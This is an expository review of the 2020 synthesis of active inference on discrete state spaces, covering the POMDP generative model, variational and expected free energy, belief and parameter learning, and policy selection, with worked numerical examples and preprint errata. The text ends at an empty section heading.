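# Lancelot Da Costa's synthesis of active inference on discrete state spaces

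## What the paper gathers and how its agent's model is specified

Active inference is a theory of how an agent, whether an animal or a program, perceives its surroundings, learns about them and decides what to do. It treats all three as statistical inference, which the agent performs with one internal model of the world. In *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020), Da Costa, Parr and colleagues collected the mathematics for the branch of the theory in which time moves in steps and the world has a finite number of possible states. The paper is a review that contains derivations and a survey of applications, but no new experiments.

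Lancelot Da Costa wrote the paper with Thomas Parr, Noor Sajid, Sebastijan Veselic, Victorita Neacsu and Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who developed active inference. They posted a preprint in January 2020, revised it in March and published the final version in the *Journal of Mathematical Psychology* that December. They argued that the field had moved so fast that readers could no longer easily see how its underlying principle related to the theories of brain function built on it, or to the code researchers ran. They offered the paper as a guide to open problems, a manual for simulating behaviour, and a source of predictions about brain activity that experimenters could test.

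A table near the start lists 20 areas of application, including addiction, dopamine, visual neglect, reading, navigation and the mountain car problem, a standard test in control engineering. Most rows describe simulations or extensions of the model, so the table is better evidence that the framework is flexible than that it is correct. For some areas, including brain imaging and utility theory, researchers checked predictions against data from people.

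Much of the content comes from an earlier paper, *Active Inference* (2017), in which Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues set out the agent's model, its plans as sequences of actions, and the equations by which neurons might update beliefs. They also simulated an agent foraging in a maze and reported that its internal variables resembled known neural signals such as place-cell activity. The 2020 paper omits the simulations and gives more room to derivations and a glossary of symbols. The 2017 agent learns several parts of its model at once. To simplify, the main text of the 2020 paper covers learning for only one part and leaves the rest to an appendix.

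### The principle and the process theory

Da Costa and colleagues distinguish two claims called "active inference", a principle and a process theory. The principle, they argue, is that any system that persists over time and has a boundary between itself and its surroundings will behave as if it were minimising variational free energy, which measures how badly its model fits past observations, and expected free energy, which scores possible courses of action. They present this as a consequence of basic assumptions about living things. The process theory is a hypothesis about how a brain might do the minimising, specifying which groups of neurons hold which quantities and how those quantities change.

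Most of the paper concerns the process theory, which would need revision if brain recordings contradicted the neural dynamics it predicts. The principle could still survive, since some other mechanism might implement it. An engineer can program the equations into a robot without accepting either the principle or the process theory.

### A model with two states and two outcomes

Building such an agent begins with its generative model, a joint probability distribution over the hidden states of the world, the outcomes the agent observes, its possible plans and any uncertain parameters. The model is called "generative" because one can run it forwards to produce imaginary observations. Inference runs it backwards, from an observation to its probable causes. In an example from the paper, the sensation of warmth is the outcome and the temperature of the heat source is the hidden state. "Belief"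 in this literature means a probability distribution and implies nothing conscious.

The model takes the form of a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. "Partially observable" means that the agent sees outcomes and never the states themselves. Over T time steps the model factorises as follows:

P(o, s, A, π) = P(π) · P(A) · P(s₁) · ∏ P(s_τ | s_τ−1, π) · ∏ P(o_τ | s_τ, A)

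Here o stands for outcomes, s for states, π for a plan and τ for a time step. The first product runs from step 2 to T, and the second from step 1 to T. The model generates a history by picking a plan, fixing the matrix A, drawing an initial state, moving from state to state according to the planned actions, and emitting one outcome at each step.

For example, a heating controller can either heat a room or wait. The room is either warm or cold, and the controller's unreliable sensor reads either "warm" or "cold". Four arrays are enough to specify the controller's model.

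| Array | What it holds | Values for the controller |
|---|---|---|
| A | Probability of each outcome, given the state | Warm room: reads warm 0.9, cold 0.1. Cold room: reads warm 0.2, cold 0.8 |
| B | Probability of the next state, given the present state and the action | Heat: a warm room stays warm 0.9, a cold room turns warm 0.8. Wait: a warm room stays warm 0.6, a cold room turns warm 0.1 |
| C | Preferences, as probabilities of outcomes | Reads warm 0.9, cold 0.1 |
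| D | Probability of each state at the first step | Warm 0.5, cold 0.5 |

A is a matrix with one row for each outcome and one column for each state, and every column sums to one. B is a stack of square matrices, one for each action. Heins, Millidge and colleagues (2022), in their paper on the Python package *pymdp*, give a convenient rule for the indices, in which the first index is always what is predicted and the later ones are what it depends on. So A[i, j] is the probability of outcome i in state j, and B[i, j, k] is the probability of moving to state i from state j under action k.

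Before any observation, these numbers give a warm reading a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. If the controller heats, the probability of a warm room at the second step rises to 0.85 and that of a warm reading to 0.795. If it waits, they fall to 0.35 and 0.445.

Surprise, in the technical sense, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to an outcome. At the first step, a warm reading has a surprise of 0.60 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and a cold reading has 0.80. An outcome with a model probability of one has a surprise of zero. The term does not refer to a feeling, so it applies to a thermostat as well as to a person.

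The March 2020 preprint wrongly describes A as the probability of states given outcomes. The journal version corrects this to outcomes given states. The controller's A has 0.9 for a warm reading in a warm room, but the probability that the room is warm, given a warm reading, is 0.45 / 0.55, or about 0.82. That second probability would drop to 0.33 if D gave a warm room a starting probability of only 0.1. A describes the sensor, so it doesn't change when the agent's expectations about the room change. The reversed probability already includes those expectations, so a programmer who put it into A would count them twice. One figure caption in the journal version loosely refers to the probabilities of "state–outcome pairs", though the accompanying formulas are conditional on the state.

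The model also need not match the world. Friston and colleagues distinguish the generative model, which belongs to the agent, from the generative process, which is the process in the environment that produces the outcomes. The temperature in a real room varies continuously and differs from corner to corner, but the controller's model has only two states. Da Costa and colleagues go further and allow that an agent's hidden states may correspond to nothing outside it.

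### Policies over a fixed horizon

In this paper, π denotes a policy, which is a sequence of actions over the time steps up to a finite horizon T. With T = 3, the controller receives three outcomes and chooses an action after each of the first two, so it has four policies: heat twice, heat then wait, wait then heat, or wait twice. Ten choices would give 1,024 policies, and a designer may allow only some of them. The policy is an unknown in the model, and the agent assigns a probability to each one, as it does to each state of the room, so planning is also an inference problem.

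This use of "policy" will confuse readers who come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards. In that field, a policy is a rule that returns an action for every situation. Friston and colleagues write the action as a function of time, u = π(t), whereas the usual policy makes it a function of the state, u = π(s). Under "heat then wait", the controller waits at the second step whatever its sensor then reads, and its list of policies does not include the rule "heat if the reading is cold".

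The agent can still react to events because it plans again at every step. In *A concise mathematical description of active inference in discrete time*, van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2025) have it draw a new policy each time, carry out the first action and discard the rest. But when the agent compares action sequences, it scores each one as if it will follow it to the end, without accounting for its ability to change course later. The fixed horizon is less of a restriction in practice, and Heins and colleagues note that an agent in their software can run indefinitely.

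### Preferences in place of rewards

In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to what happens, and the agent seeks the largest total. The designer of an active inference agent instead specifies its goals through C, a probability distribution over what the agent will observe, and gives high probability to whatever it should seek. In Heins and colleagues' example of body temperature, an agent whose model assigns high probability to observing 37 degrees satisfies its preferences when it observes that temperature. Da Costa and colleagues compare this to an optimism bias. The agent rates plans that lead to preferred outcomes as more plausible, and acts on the plausible plans.

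The agent compares a plan with C using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The calculation takes the logarithm of the ratio of the first distribution's probability to the second's for each outcome, then averages these logarithms using the first distribution as weights. The divergence is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise, and swapping them generally changes it. The controller's predicted readings diverge from its preferred ones by 0.05 nats if it heats and 0.64 if it waits, so heating fits its preferences much better.

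A hypothetical third action that guarantees a warm reading shows how C differs from a reward function. Its divergence from C is 0.11 nats, which is worse than heating. An agent maximising reward for warm readings would choose the guarantee, but an agent matching a distribution aims for nine warm readings in ten, so ten in ten is too many. However, expected free energy also penalises plans whose outcomes are hard to predict, and with these numbers that penalty is large enough to make the guaranteed reading the better choice overall.

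Rewards and preferences can be converted into each other. Friston and colleagues write utility as the logarithm of the preferred probability, U = ln P(o), so a designer who has a list of rewards can exponentiate them and rescale the results to sum to one. Adding a constant to every reward does not change the resulting preferences, but doubling every reward would raise the controller's preference for warm readings from 0.9 to about 0.99. A reward maximiser would still rank its plans the same way, but the designer of an active inference agent has to decide on the scale of the rewards, because it sets how much preferences count against the other terms in the score.

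Using the letter C for preferences is more a convention of the field than of this paper. The synthesis defines A, B and D in its glossary but not C, which labels preferences in a later figure on brain anatomy. The 2017 paper uses U instead.

Da Costa and colleagues allow preferences over states as well as outcomes. The controller could prefer a warm room or a warm reading, and these goals differ because its sensor reads "warm" in a cold room one time in five. They recommend preferences over outcomes when the agent does not yet know its model, or when its set of states is still changing. The 2017 paper and pymdp both put preferences on outcomes.

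Calling preferences probabilities is awkward because the controller now has two probabilities for a warm reading at the first step, 0.55 from A and D and 0.9 from C. Da Costa and colleagues place preferences inside the generative model, as do Heins and colleagues. The latter explain that preferences matter only when the agent chooses a policy, because only future outcomes are still open. Van Oostrum and colleagues keep the preference distribution separate from the model and assume that someone has given it to the agent. Their arrangement seems clearer because it shows that "minimising surprise" could refer to either number, so a reader has to check which one an author means.

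### Use as a reference

Van Oostrum and colleagues use the synthesis in a paper published in the same journal in May 2025, written partly for readers who know the literature but cannot follow its derivations. They relate their rule for choosing policies to equation 10 of the synthesis, and their learning rules to equations 21, A.6 and A.7. They switch to standard notation where they think it is clearer, and they infer states by applying Bayes' rule directly.

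Their worked example shows how the arrays grow. An agent in a T-shaped maze can be in four locations, and the reward can be in either arm, so there are eight states. Each outcome combines a location, one of three results (reward, loss or neither) and one of two cues, so there are 24 outcomes. The agent has four actions, and its preferences weight reward, neither and loss in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1. One location holds a cue that reveals with certainty where the reward is. That certainty puts zeros and ones into A, but the glossary of the synthesis requires every probability to be above zero. This requirement matters in practice because the equations of the synthesis take logarithms of these entries, and zero has no finite logarithm.

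Da Costa and colleagues point to SPM, a MATLAB package that neuroscientists originally developed to analyse brain images. Its routine spm_MDP_VB_X.m takes the arrays as input and simulates the agent. The routine infers states with a somewhat different approximation from the one the paper derives, so its output may not match a hand calculation from the paper's equations.

Heins and colleagues wrote pymdp because MATLAB licences cost money and because SPM packs nearly everything into a single function. Users of pymdp must supply A and B. C and D are optional and default to uniform distributions, so an agent without a specified C has no preference between outcomes. In a shorter article in the *Journal of Open Source Software*, Heins and colleagues cite the synthesis for the practice of simulating active inference in discrete time and space, but they credit SPM's toolbox, which they call the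 "current gold-standard", as the direct inspiration for their code.

The family is still in use. In *Announcement*, a message to a mailing list for researchers, Heins presents pymdp 1.0.0, which is rebuilt on JAX, a numerical library that computes derivatives automatically and runs on graphics processors. The rebuild makes it easier to fit the models to people's recorded choices. According to pymdp's *Release Notes*, the older version remains available as a legacy module. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source packages, listed version 1.0.3 in mid-June 2026, with 7,348 downloads in the preceding month. Agents in the new series still run on discrete POMDPs, but the series adds exact methods for inferring states. It also adds a tree search in which later actions can depend on outcomes the agent has yet to see, which loosens the restriction to fixed sequences.

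## Inferring hidden states and learning the model

Once its arrays are specified, the agent can infer hidden states from outcomes. Bayes' rule gives the exact answer, known as the posterior, but it divides by the total probability of the outcomes. To find that total, the agent must sum over every policy and every sequence of states, and integrate over every possible matrix A. Two states and ten time steps already allow 1,024 state sequences for each policy. So the agent keeps an approximate distribution, Q, and adjusts it to match the exact posterior as closely as it can.

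### Free energy as a bound on surprise

Let z stand for everything the agent does not know: the states, the policy and A. The KL divergence of Q from the posterior is

KL[Q(z) ‖ P(z | o)] = E_Q[ln Q(z) − ln P(z | o)]

where E_Q is an average weighted by Q. The agent cannot calculate this directly, because it contains the posterior. By Bayes' rule, P(z | o) equals P(o, z) / P(o), and substituting this gives

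KL[Q(z) ‖ P(z | o)] = E_Q[ln Q(z) − ln P(o, z)] + ln P(o)

The first term on the right is the variational free energy, F. Computing it requires only Q and the joint distribution, which the designer has already written down. Rearranging gives F = −ln P(o) + KL[Q(z) ‖ P(z | o)], so F is surprise plus a quantity that is never negative. It equals surprise only when Q matches the posterior exactly. In the March 2020 preprint, Da Costa and colleagues wrote that F "measures" the improbability of observations. In the journal version, they changed this to "bounds", which is more accurate, and added that the size of the gap is generally unknowable.

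Once the agent has observed an outcome, revising Q closes the gap but does not change the surprise. The agent can only change the surprise by changing its model or by acting so that it observes different outcomes.

F also splits into two parts:

F = KL[Q(z) ‖ P(z)] − E_Q[ln P(o | z)]

The first part is complexity, which measures how far the agent's beliefs have moved from its prior. The second is accuracy, which measures how well those beliefs account for the outcomes. Suppose outcome 1 has probability 0.8 in state 1 and 0.2 in state 2, and D is (0.5, 0.5). The agent sees outcome 1, which has a surprise of 0.693 nats.

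| Belief in state 1 | Complexity | Accuracy | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | −0.916 | 0.916 |
| 0.80 | 0.193 | −0.500 | 0.693 |
| 0.99 | 0.637 | −0.237 | 0.874 |

The belief of 0.99 fits the outcome best, but it is so far from the prior that F is higher than at 0.80. F is lowest at 0.80, the exact posterior, where it equals the surprise.

### Updating beliefs about states

To make F manageable for a whole history, Da Costa and colleagues restrict Q to the form

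Q(s, A, π) = Q(A) · Q(π) · ∏ Q(s_τ | π)

This is a mean-field approximation, which treats beliefs about different variables as independent, although beliefs about states can still depend on the policy. For each policy, the agent stores one short list of probabilities per time step rather than a probability for every complete sequence of states.

The agent then minimises F separately for each policy. It starts from a provisional belief s_τ about each step and works out the gradient, which is how F would change if each probability moved slightly. Apart from a constant, the gradient at step τ is

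ln s_τ − (evidence from the outcome + evidence from the previous state + evidence from the next state)

The agent keeps a score, v, for each possible state and repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from it. After each subtraction, it converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentiated scores. The agent finishes when its beliefs stop changing, at which point ln s_τ equals the combined evidence up to a constant.

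The evidence about a state depends on when the state occurs. For the first state, it consists of D, the first outcome and the current belief about the second state. For a later state, up to the present, it consists of that state's outcome and the beliefs about the states on either side. A future state has no outcome yet, so the evidence comes only from beliefs about neighbouring states. The agent therefore predicts the future and revises its beliefs about the past in the same calculation.

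The paper's formula includes a "next state" term at every time step, even the last, which has no next state. Kenny (2026), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, derives nearly the same updates from standard mean-field methods and drops that term at the final step. Kenny also updates one time step at a time, which guarantees that F never rises. Updating all the steps together gives the same guarantee only if the adjustments are small.

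An agent can save computation by filtering, which leaves its beliefs about past states unchanged. Smoothing revises all of them and reaches a lower F. The agent in *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026) filters when it learns ordinary transitions and smooths when it learns a graph in which several hidden states can produce the same outcome.

### A worked example with an uncertain sensor

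An agent that is still learning A stores its belief about A as Dirichlet counts. These act like a tally of how often each outcome has occurred in each state, although they need not be whole numbers. Suppose the counts for outcomes 1 and 2 are 8 and 2 in state 1, and 2 and 8 in state 2. The mean probabilities are then 0.8 and 0.2, as before. When the agent sees outcome 1, exact Bayes gives state 1 a probability of 0.80.

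The paper's rule gives 0.831. The difference arises because F contains the expected logarithm of A, which is lower than the logarithm of A's mean. For Dirichlet counts, the expected logarithm is ψ(count) − ψ(total), where ψ is the digamma function, which is similar to the logarithm.

| | Log of the mean | Expected log |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1 in state 1 | −0.223 | −0.236 |
| Outcome 1 in state 2 | −1.609 | −1.829 |

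The reduction is larger where the count is small, so state 2 loses more support than state 1. D has no effect because it is uniform. The softmax of −0.236 and −1.829 gives 0.831 and 0.169. With a hundred times as many counts in the same proportions, the two methods would give the same results to three decimal places. The two expressions look almost identical in the paper's notation, and its glossary includes a warning not to confuse them.

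### Learning by adding counts

At the end of a trial the agent updates its counts:

new a = a + Σ o_τ ⊗ s_τ

The symbol ⊗ denotes an outer product, which here places the agent's belief about the state in the row for the observed outcome. This belief is averaged over policies, weighted by their probabilities. The formula comes from setting to zero the gradient of F with respect to the expected logarithm of A.

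In the example, the row for outcome 1 changes from (8, 2) to (8.831, 2.169), and the other row stays the same. The mean probability of outcome 1 in state 1 rises from 0.800 to 8.831 / 10.831, or 0.815. It also rises in state 2, from 0.200 to 0.213, because the agent is not certain which state it was in.

Every outcome adds one count in total, and the rule never removes counts, so each new outcome tends to move the means less than the one before. Da Costa and colleagues note that the agent's growing confidence is fine while the environment stays much the same, but makes the agent slower to adapt when it changes.

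The rule is also an approximation. Van Oostrum and colleagues show that when states are hidden, the exact posterior over parameters is a sum of terms, one for each state that might have caused the outcome, rather than a Dirichlet distribution. In the example, the exact posterior puts weight 0.8 on adding a full count to state 1, and 0.2 on adding it to state 2. After ten outcomes the sum could have 1,024 terms. The paper's rule replaces this sum with a single Dirichlet distribution for each state and splits the count between them. The error is small here, since the exact mean for outcome 1 in state 1 is 0.8145 and the rule gives 0.8153.

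Van Oostrum and colleagues identify the rule as one pass of a standard algorithm, coordinate ascent, which alternates between updating states and updating parameters until neither changes. The active inference version infers the states with the old counts, updates the counts and stops. If the agent kept alternating, its belief in state 1 would settle at about 0.821 instead of 0.831.

### Why beliefs become overconfident over time

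Treating time steps as independent causes larger errors. Suppose the agent knows A (0.8 and 0.2, as before) and a state persists from one step to the next with probability 0.9. The agent has seen outcome 1 at the first step and nothing yet at the second. The exact probabilities of state 1 are 0.80 now and 0.74 at the next step, but the mean-field rule gives 0.955 and 0.881.

The agent's belief about the second step comes entirely from its belief about the first, but it feeds back into the first as if it were new evidence. This makes the agent surer about the present than it should be, since it has not yet observed the future. Parr, Markovic and colleagues (2019) compare this scheme with two alternatives in *Neuronal message passing using Mean-field, Bethe, and Marginal approximations*.

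The Bethe approximation keeps joint probabilities for neighbouring pairs of states and leads to the belief propagation algorithm. Each message between time steps leaves out whatever came from the receiving step, so the agent doesn't count evidence twice. The algorithm gives exact answers for a simple chain of states but may not converge in models whose connections form loops.

The marginal approximation is a compromise. Like the mean-field scheme, it computes each message from the current belief about the neighbouring state. But it averages the transition probabilities before taking the logarithm, then halves the result to offset the double counting.

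| Approximation | State 1, first step | State 1, second step | Neural populations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field | 0.955 | 0.881 | 2nmt |
| Marginal | 0.835 | 0.645 | 2nmt |
| Bethe | 0.800 | 0.740 | 4nmt |

The last column gives Parr and colleagues' estimate for a network of neurons that tracks n kinds of state, each with m values, over t steps. The marginal scheme comes close to the exact answer at the first step but gives too uncertain an answer at the second. The final state has a neighbour on one side only, so it receives a single message, weighted by one half. Parr and colleagues suggest that this factor of one half could be tuned to data.

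Da Costa and colleagues teach the mean-field version because it is easier to explain and most of the earlier literature used it. SPM's routine used the marginal version, which keeps the simple architecture and gives better inferences. It therefore produces less confident beliefs than the paper's equations.

### Changing the structure of the model

Adding counts changes the numbers in A but not the number of states, whereas structure learning changes the model's variables and the connections between them. Da Costa and colleagues assume that agents start with some innate preferences that experience cannot alter, such as those about body temperature. The rest of the model can shrink or grow to raise the model's evidence, P(o), which is the probability the model gives to everything the agent has observed.

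Bayesian model reduction tests whether a simpler model would have done better, without fitting that model to the data again. Let P(A) be the current prior and P̃(A) a simpler one. Writing out Bayes' rule for both priors and dividing one by the other leads to

ln P̃(o) − ln P(o) = ln E[P̃(A) / P(A)]

The average on the right uses the posterior the agent already has, or its approximation Q(A). A positive result favours the simpler model.

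Suppose an agent knows which state it is in and starts with counts of 1 and 1 for two possible outcomes, so it considers them equally likely. It then sees each outcome three times. The simpler model fixes both probabilities at one half. The average ratio is 2.19 (a log ratio of +0.78 nats), so the agent should adopt the simpler model. If it had instead seen outcome 1 all six times, the ratio would be 0.11 (−2.21 nats), and it should keep the adjustable parameter.

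In earlier simulations of abstract rule learning, researchers applied reduction at the end of each trial to model sleep and reflection. Reduction removed redundant parameters and kept the agent from becoming overconfident, which partly compensates for a learning rule that only adds counts.

Model expansion is the reverse of reduction: the agent adds states if the gain in accuracy outweighs any increase in complexity. In one version, the designer supplies spare states whose columns in A are uninformative. For example, when an agent that has only seen birds sees a cat, the observation is very unlikely under its bird states. A spare state spreads its probability evenly over observations, so it explains the cat better. The agent adds most of the count to the spare state's column, which begins to describe cats. Reduction can later merge similar concepts and free their states for reuse.

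Da Costa and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet laid out a complete set of mechanisms by which biological agents learn structure. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) extends the methods they described by having the agent use model reduction to choose actions as well as to simplify its model afterwards. The agent treats each candidate structure as a reduced version of one full model, and calculates how much a planned action would help it decide between the candidates. It must learn the full model, including the consequences of its actions, before it can compare them.

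*Cognitive behavior emerging in mechanical systems through reservoir encoding and active inference* (2026) deletes states from the model, whereas an earlier application of reduction reset the unwanted states but kept the arrays the same size. After 600 time steps of learning, the procedure removes selected states from D, A and B, along with their associated actions, and rescales the remaining probabilities. The agent then runs for another 400 steps with the smaller model.

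Other researchers build hierarchies of models. Kenny describes stacking one model on another, with a slower clock at each higher level, and *Renormalising Generative Models for Active Inference* (2026) covers the foundations and derivations of renormalising models. The two reduction methods need a larger model to cut down, so they leave open how an agent acquires a suitable one.

### A hypothesis about neurons

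Da Costa and colleagues propose that a brain could carry out these updates, with the running score v as the average membrane potential of a group of neurons and the probability s as its average firing rate. A firing rate has an upper limit because neurons need time to recover between spikes, and the softmax function likewise keeps s between zero and one. The softmax also makes the groups compete, since one probability can rise only if others fall. This resembles how neighbouring neurons inhibit each other.

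The proposal also separates fast processes from slow ones. The eyes sample a scene about four times a second, and the beliefs would settle between samples. Synapses would change more slowly and encode the counts. The link between an outcome and a state strengthens when both are active together, as in Hebbian learning, where connections grow between neurons that fire together. Model reduction would correspond to the loss of synapses, perhaps during sleep.

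The match is less close for the expected logarithm of A. Adding to a count requires only the activity on the two sides of a synapse, but computing ψ(count) − ψ(total) also requires the total for that state's column, so a synapse that stored only its own count could not compute it.

Different approximations also imply different neural circuits. In the mean-field and marginal schemes, neurons represent beliefs and prediction errors, while Parr and colleagues' version of belief propagation needs extra groups of neurons to represent the messages. *A detailed theory of thalamic and cortical microcircuits for predictive visual inference* proposes a circuit of this second kind, in which a separate neuron generally computes each outgoing message and sends it along its axon. Da Costa and colleagues call the marginal scheme the most biologically plausible, but Parr and colleagues base their case for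 it on the simplicity of the network and the quality of its inferences, not on recordings from neurons. They also point out that belief propagation might not need the extra groups if different branches of a single neuron could hold different messages.

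## Scoring plans by expected free energy and choosing an action

The agent chooses between plans, called policies, by comparing their expected free energy, G, which it computes for each policy from the states it predicts under that policy. A lower G is better. In the main text of the synthesis, G applies to one future time step, usually the last that the policy covers.

### Risk and ambiguity

Da Costa and colleagues build G from risk and ambiguity. If the agent already knows A, the formula is

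G(π) = KL[Q(s | π) ‖ P(s)] + E_Q[H[P(o | s)]]

Risk is the KL divergence of the predicted states from the preferred states, P(s). Ambiguity is the average entropy, H, of the outcomes that those predicted states produce. Entropy measures unpredictability. It is zero for an outcome that is certain and 0.693 nats for a fair coin toss. Switching on a light in a dark room lowers ambiguity because what the agent sees then depends more reliably on what is in the room.

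Suppose an agent slightly prefers state 1 to state 2, with preferences of 0.55 and 0.45. State 1 produces outcomes 1 and 2 with equal probability, while state 2 produces outcome 1 with probability 0.9. Plan 1 leads to state 1 with probability 0.9, and plan 2 leads to state 2 with probability 0.9.

| Plan | Risk | Ambiguity | G | Probability of plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.293 | 0.656 | 0.949 | 0.467 |
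| 2 | 0.453 | 0.362 | 0.815 | 0.533 |

Plan 1 has the lower risk, but plan 2 has the lower G because the two outcomes are equally likely in state 1. The agent gives up its preferred state for a more predictable outcome, even though nothing in the example depends on predicting it. If its preference for state 1 were above about 0.59, the agent would choose plan 1.

An appendix to the March 2020 preprint multiplies the ambiguity term by a weight, β. Setting β to zero leaves only risk, and setting it to one gives expected free energy. In this example, the choice switches from plan 1 to plan 2 when β rises above about 0.55, so the paper's argument for setting β to one affects which plan is chosen.

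Programmers who work from that preprint should also check its equation 49, which omits a logarithm. It gives risk as s · (s − log C) instead of s · (log s − log C), the correct form used in equation 43. In this example, the error changes the two risks to 1.438 and 1.598 but leaves the gap between them the same, because both plans split their probability 0.9 to 0.1. The example would therefore not reveal the error, which could put plans that differ in certainty in the wrong order.

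### Novelty

An agent that is still learning A also subtracts a novelty term, which is how much it expects to learn about A from the outcome. The main text of the synthesis includes novelty in a formula over states and A together, and the preprint's appendix writes it as a separate term.

Suppose the agent has one Dirichlet count for each of two outcomes in some state. Averaging over every possible A, it predicts that the outcomes are equally likely, which gives an entropy of 0.693 nats. But most of the possible matrices make one outcome more likely than the other, so the average entropy across all of them is only 0.500 nats. The difference, 0.193 nats, is the novelty. Because G subtracts the novelty, it penalises only the noise that would remain after learning.

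The paper approximates novelty by taking ½(1/count − 1/total) for each outcome and averaging over outcomes.

| Counts for each of two outcomes | Approximation | Exact value |
|---|---|---|
| 1/64 | 16 | 0.668 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.193 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.024 |

With two outcomes, the approximation reduces to one divided by twice the total count, so the agent's curiosity about a state falls steadily as it gains experience of that state. The approximation works well when the count is ten but badly when it is very small.

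This matters for a simulation in *Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020), in which a rat explores an 8×8 maze where some squares give a mild shock. The rat starts with counts of 1/64, so the formula gives an unvisited square 16 nats of novelty, while the costs of a shock and a safe outcome differ by only 2 nats. With no preferred location, the rat visited nearly every square in 64 moves. When the simulation scored plans by expected cost alone, the rat returned to its starting square after one move and stayed there. The exact formula would also favour new squares, but the inflated number may partly explain the rat's readiness to risk a shock.

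### Value and information

G can also be rearranged as

G(π) = −extrinsic value − information gain + expected evidence bound

Extrinsic value is the average log preference for the predicted outcomes, and it plays the role of reward. Information gain is how much the agent expects its beliefs to change when it sees the outcome. It includes novelty and information about states, which is called "salience". The expected evidence bound, which is never negative, compares the beliefs the agent would form after each outcome with those it would form if it had started from its preferred distribution.

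To apply this to the two plans, the agent needs preferences over outcomes. Passing the preferred states through A gives 0.68 for outcome 1 and 0.32 for outcome 2.

| Plan | Extrinsic value | Information gain | Expected evidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.732 | 0.034 | 0.250 |
| 2 | −0.491 | 0.043 | 0.367 |

Apart from rounding, these figures reproduce the earlier scores of 0.949 and 0.815.

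Da Costa and colleagues show that several established theories correspond to G with some of its terms missing. Without preferences, only expected information gain remains, which Bayesian experimental design maximises when choosing an experiment. If outcomes reveal states perfectly, ambiguity disappears and G reduces to risk, which KL control minimises. Removing information gain as well leaves expected utility. With neither ambiguity nor preferences, the agent maximises the entropy of its future states, which keeps a wide range of states open to it.

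| What the agent optimises | Choice in the example |
|---|---|
| Information gain (experimental design) | Plan 2 |
| Risk over states (KL control) | Plan 1 |
| Extrinsic value of outcomes (expected utility) | Plan 2 |
| Entropy of states (maximum entropy) | Tie |

The correspondence shows that G contains these quantities, but combining them does not necessarily make an agent do better, since each theory suits a different problem.

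In both versions of the synthesis, the figure caption describing these cases mistakenly says that KL control results from removing risk, when it results from removing ambiguity. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) has the correct wording in its version of the figure.

### Preferences over states or outcomes

Equation 15 of the synthesis replaces risk over states with risk over outcomes, on the assumption that the expected evidence bound is close to zero. That assumption fails in the example. Risk over outcomes is only 0.042 for plan 1 and 0.086 for plan 2, so the discarded bound makes up more than four-fifths of the original risk for both plans.

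The term is zero when each outcome identifies its state with certainty, or when the plan's predicted states match the preferred ones. It is large here because the outcomes give little information about the states.

With risk over outcomes, G becomes 0.699 for plan 1 and 0.448 for plan 2. The agent still chooses plan 2, with a probability of 0.562 instead of 0.533. But if its preferences over states were 0.65 and 0.35, the two forms would disagree:

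| Form of risk | G for plan 1 | G for plan 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 0.824 | 1.025 | Plan 1 |
| Outcomes | 0.677 | 0.484 | Plan 2 |

A preference for state 1 becomes only a weak preference over outcomes, because state 1 produces both outcomes equally often. The conversion therefore loses much of what the designer specified.

An implementer should use risk over states when the goal concerns the world itself and the likelihood matrix A is reliable, and risk over outcomes otherwise. Da Costa and colleagues note that SPM's routine uses risk over outcomes, so someone with preferences over states should not assume it will rank plans as risk over states would.

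### From scores to an action

The agent converts its scores into probabilities by applying the softmax function to −G, so plans with lower, and therefore better, scores are more probable. Equation 41 of the March preprint, which covers an agent that averages G over several future time steps, omits the minus sign. As printed, it would make the worst plan the most probable. The June 2020 preprint of *Sophisticated Inference* also omits the minus sign in its rule for choosing actions.

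A footnote in the March preprint makes these probabilities also depend on E, a prior over policies that can represent habit, and F, each policy's variational free energy. The footnote subtracts the logarithm of E, which would make habitual policies less likely, so a programmer who stores E as probabilities should add the logarithm instead.

For each possible action, the agent adds up the probabilities of all the policies that prescribe it now, then takes the action with the highest total. That action may not be the first step of the most probable policy. Suppose "left, left" has probability 0.40, "right, left" has 0.35 and "right, right" has 0.25. The most probable policy begins with left, but right has a total of 0.60, so the agent goes right.

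Summing over policies makes sense if the agent is unsure which policy is best, but it also gives weight to policies the agent may never follow. A precision parameter, γ, controls how much weight they get by multiplying G before the softmax. In this example, doubling γ still leaves right ahead, with a probability of 0.54, while tripling it puts left ahead, with 0.52. At very high values of γ, the best policy alone determines the action.

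The agent in the synthesis always takes the action with the highest total probability. If it instead sampled a policy according to its probability, as in van Oostrum and colleagues' version, it would go left 40% of the time. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues point out that such sampling adds random exploration to the directed exploration that G already provides.

### The cost of planning ahead

An agent choosing among four actions at each of ten steps has 1,048,576 possible plans. Da Costa and colleagues suggest pruning, in which the agent stops evaluating a plan once its score is much worse than the best so far, and gives it a very low probability. They cite evidence that people do something similar, abandoning a line of thought when they meet a large loss.

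When an agent adds up a plan's expected free energy G step by step, risk and ambiguity can never lower the total. A plan whose running total already exceeds a finished plan's score therefore cannot finish with a lower score. Novelty weakens this guarantee because it is subtracted from G, so a later step could bring the total of a plan the agent has dropped below the finished plan's score.

Da Costa and his co-authors acknowledge that pruning is unlikely to be enough for complex models. They consider hierarchical models more promising, in which upper levels set the context for short plans below. For example, a designer might divide the ten steps into five blocks of two and have the agent choose one of four subgoals for each block at the upper level. That leaves 1,024 plans at the upper level and 16 within each block. The saving depends on finding subgoals that suit the task, and the synthesis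 does not explain how an agent would find them.

### Planning with later choices in view

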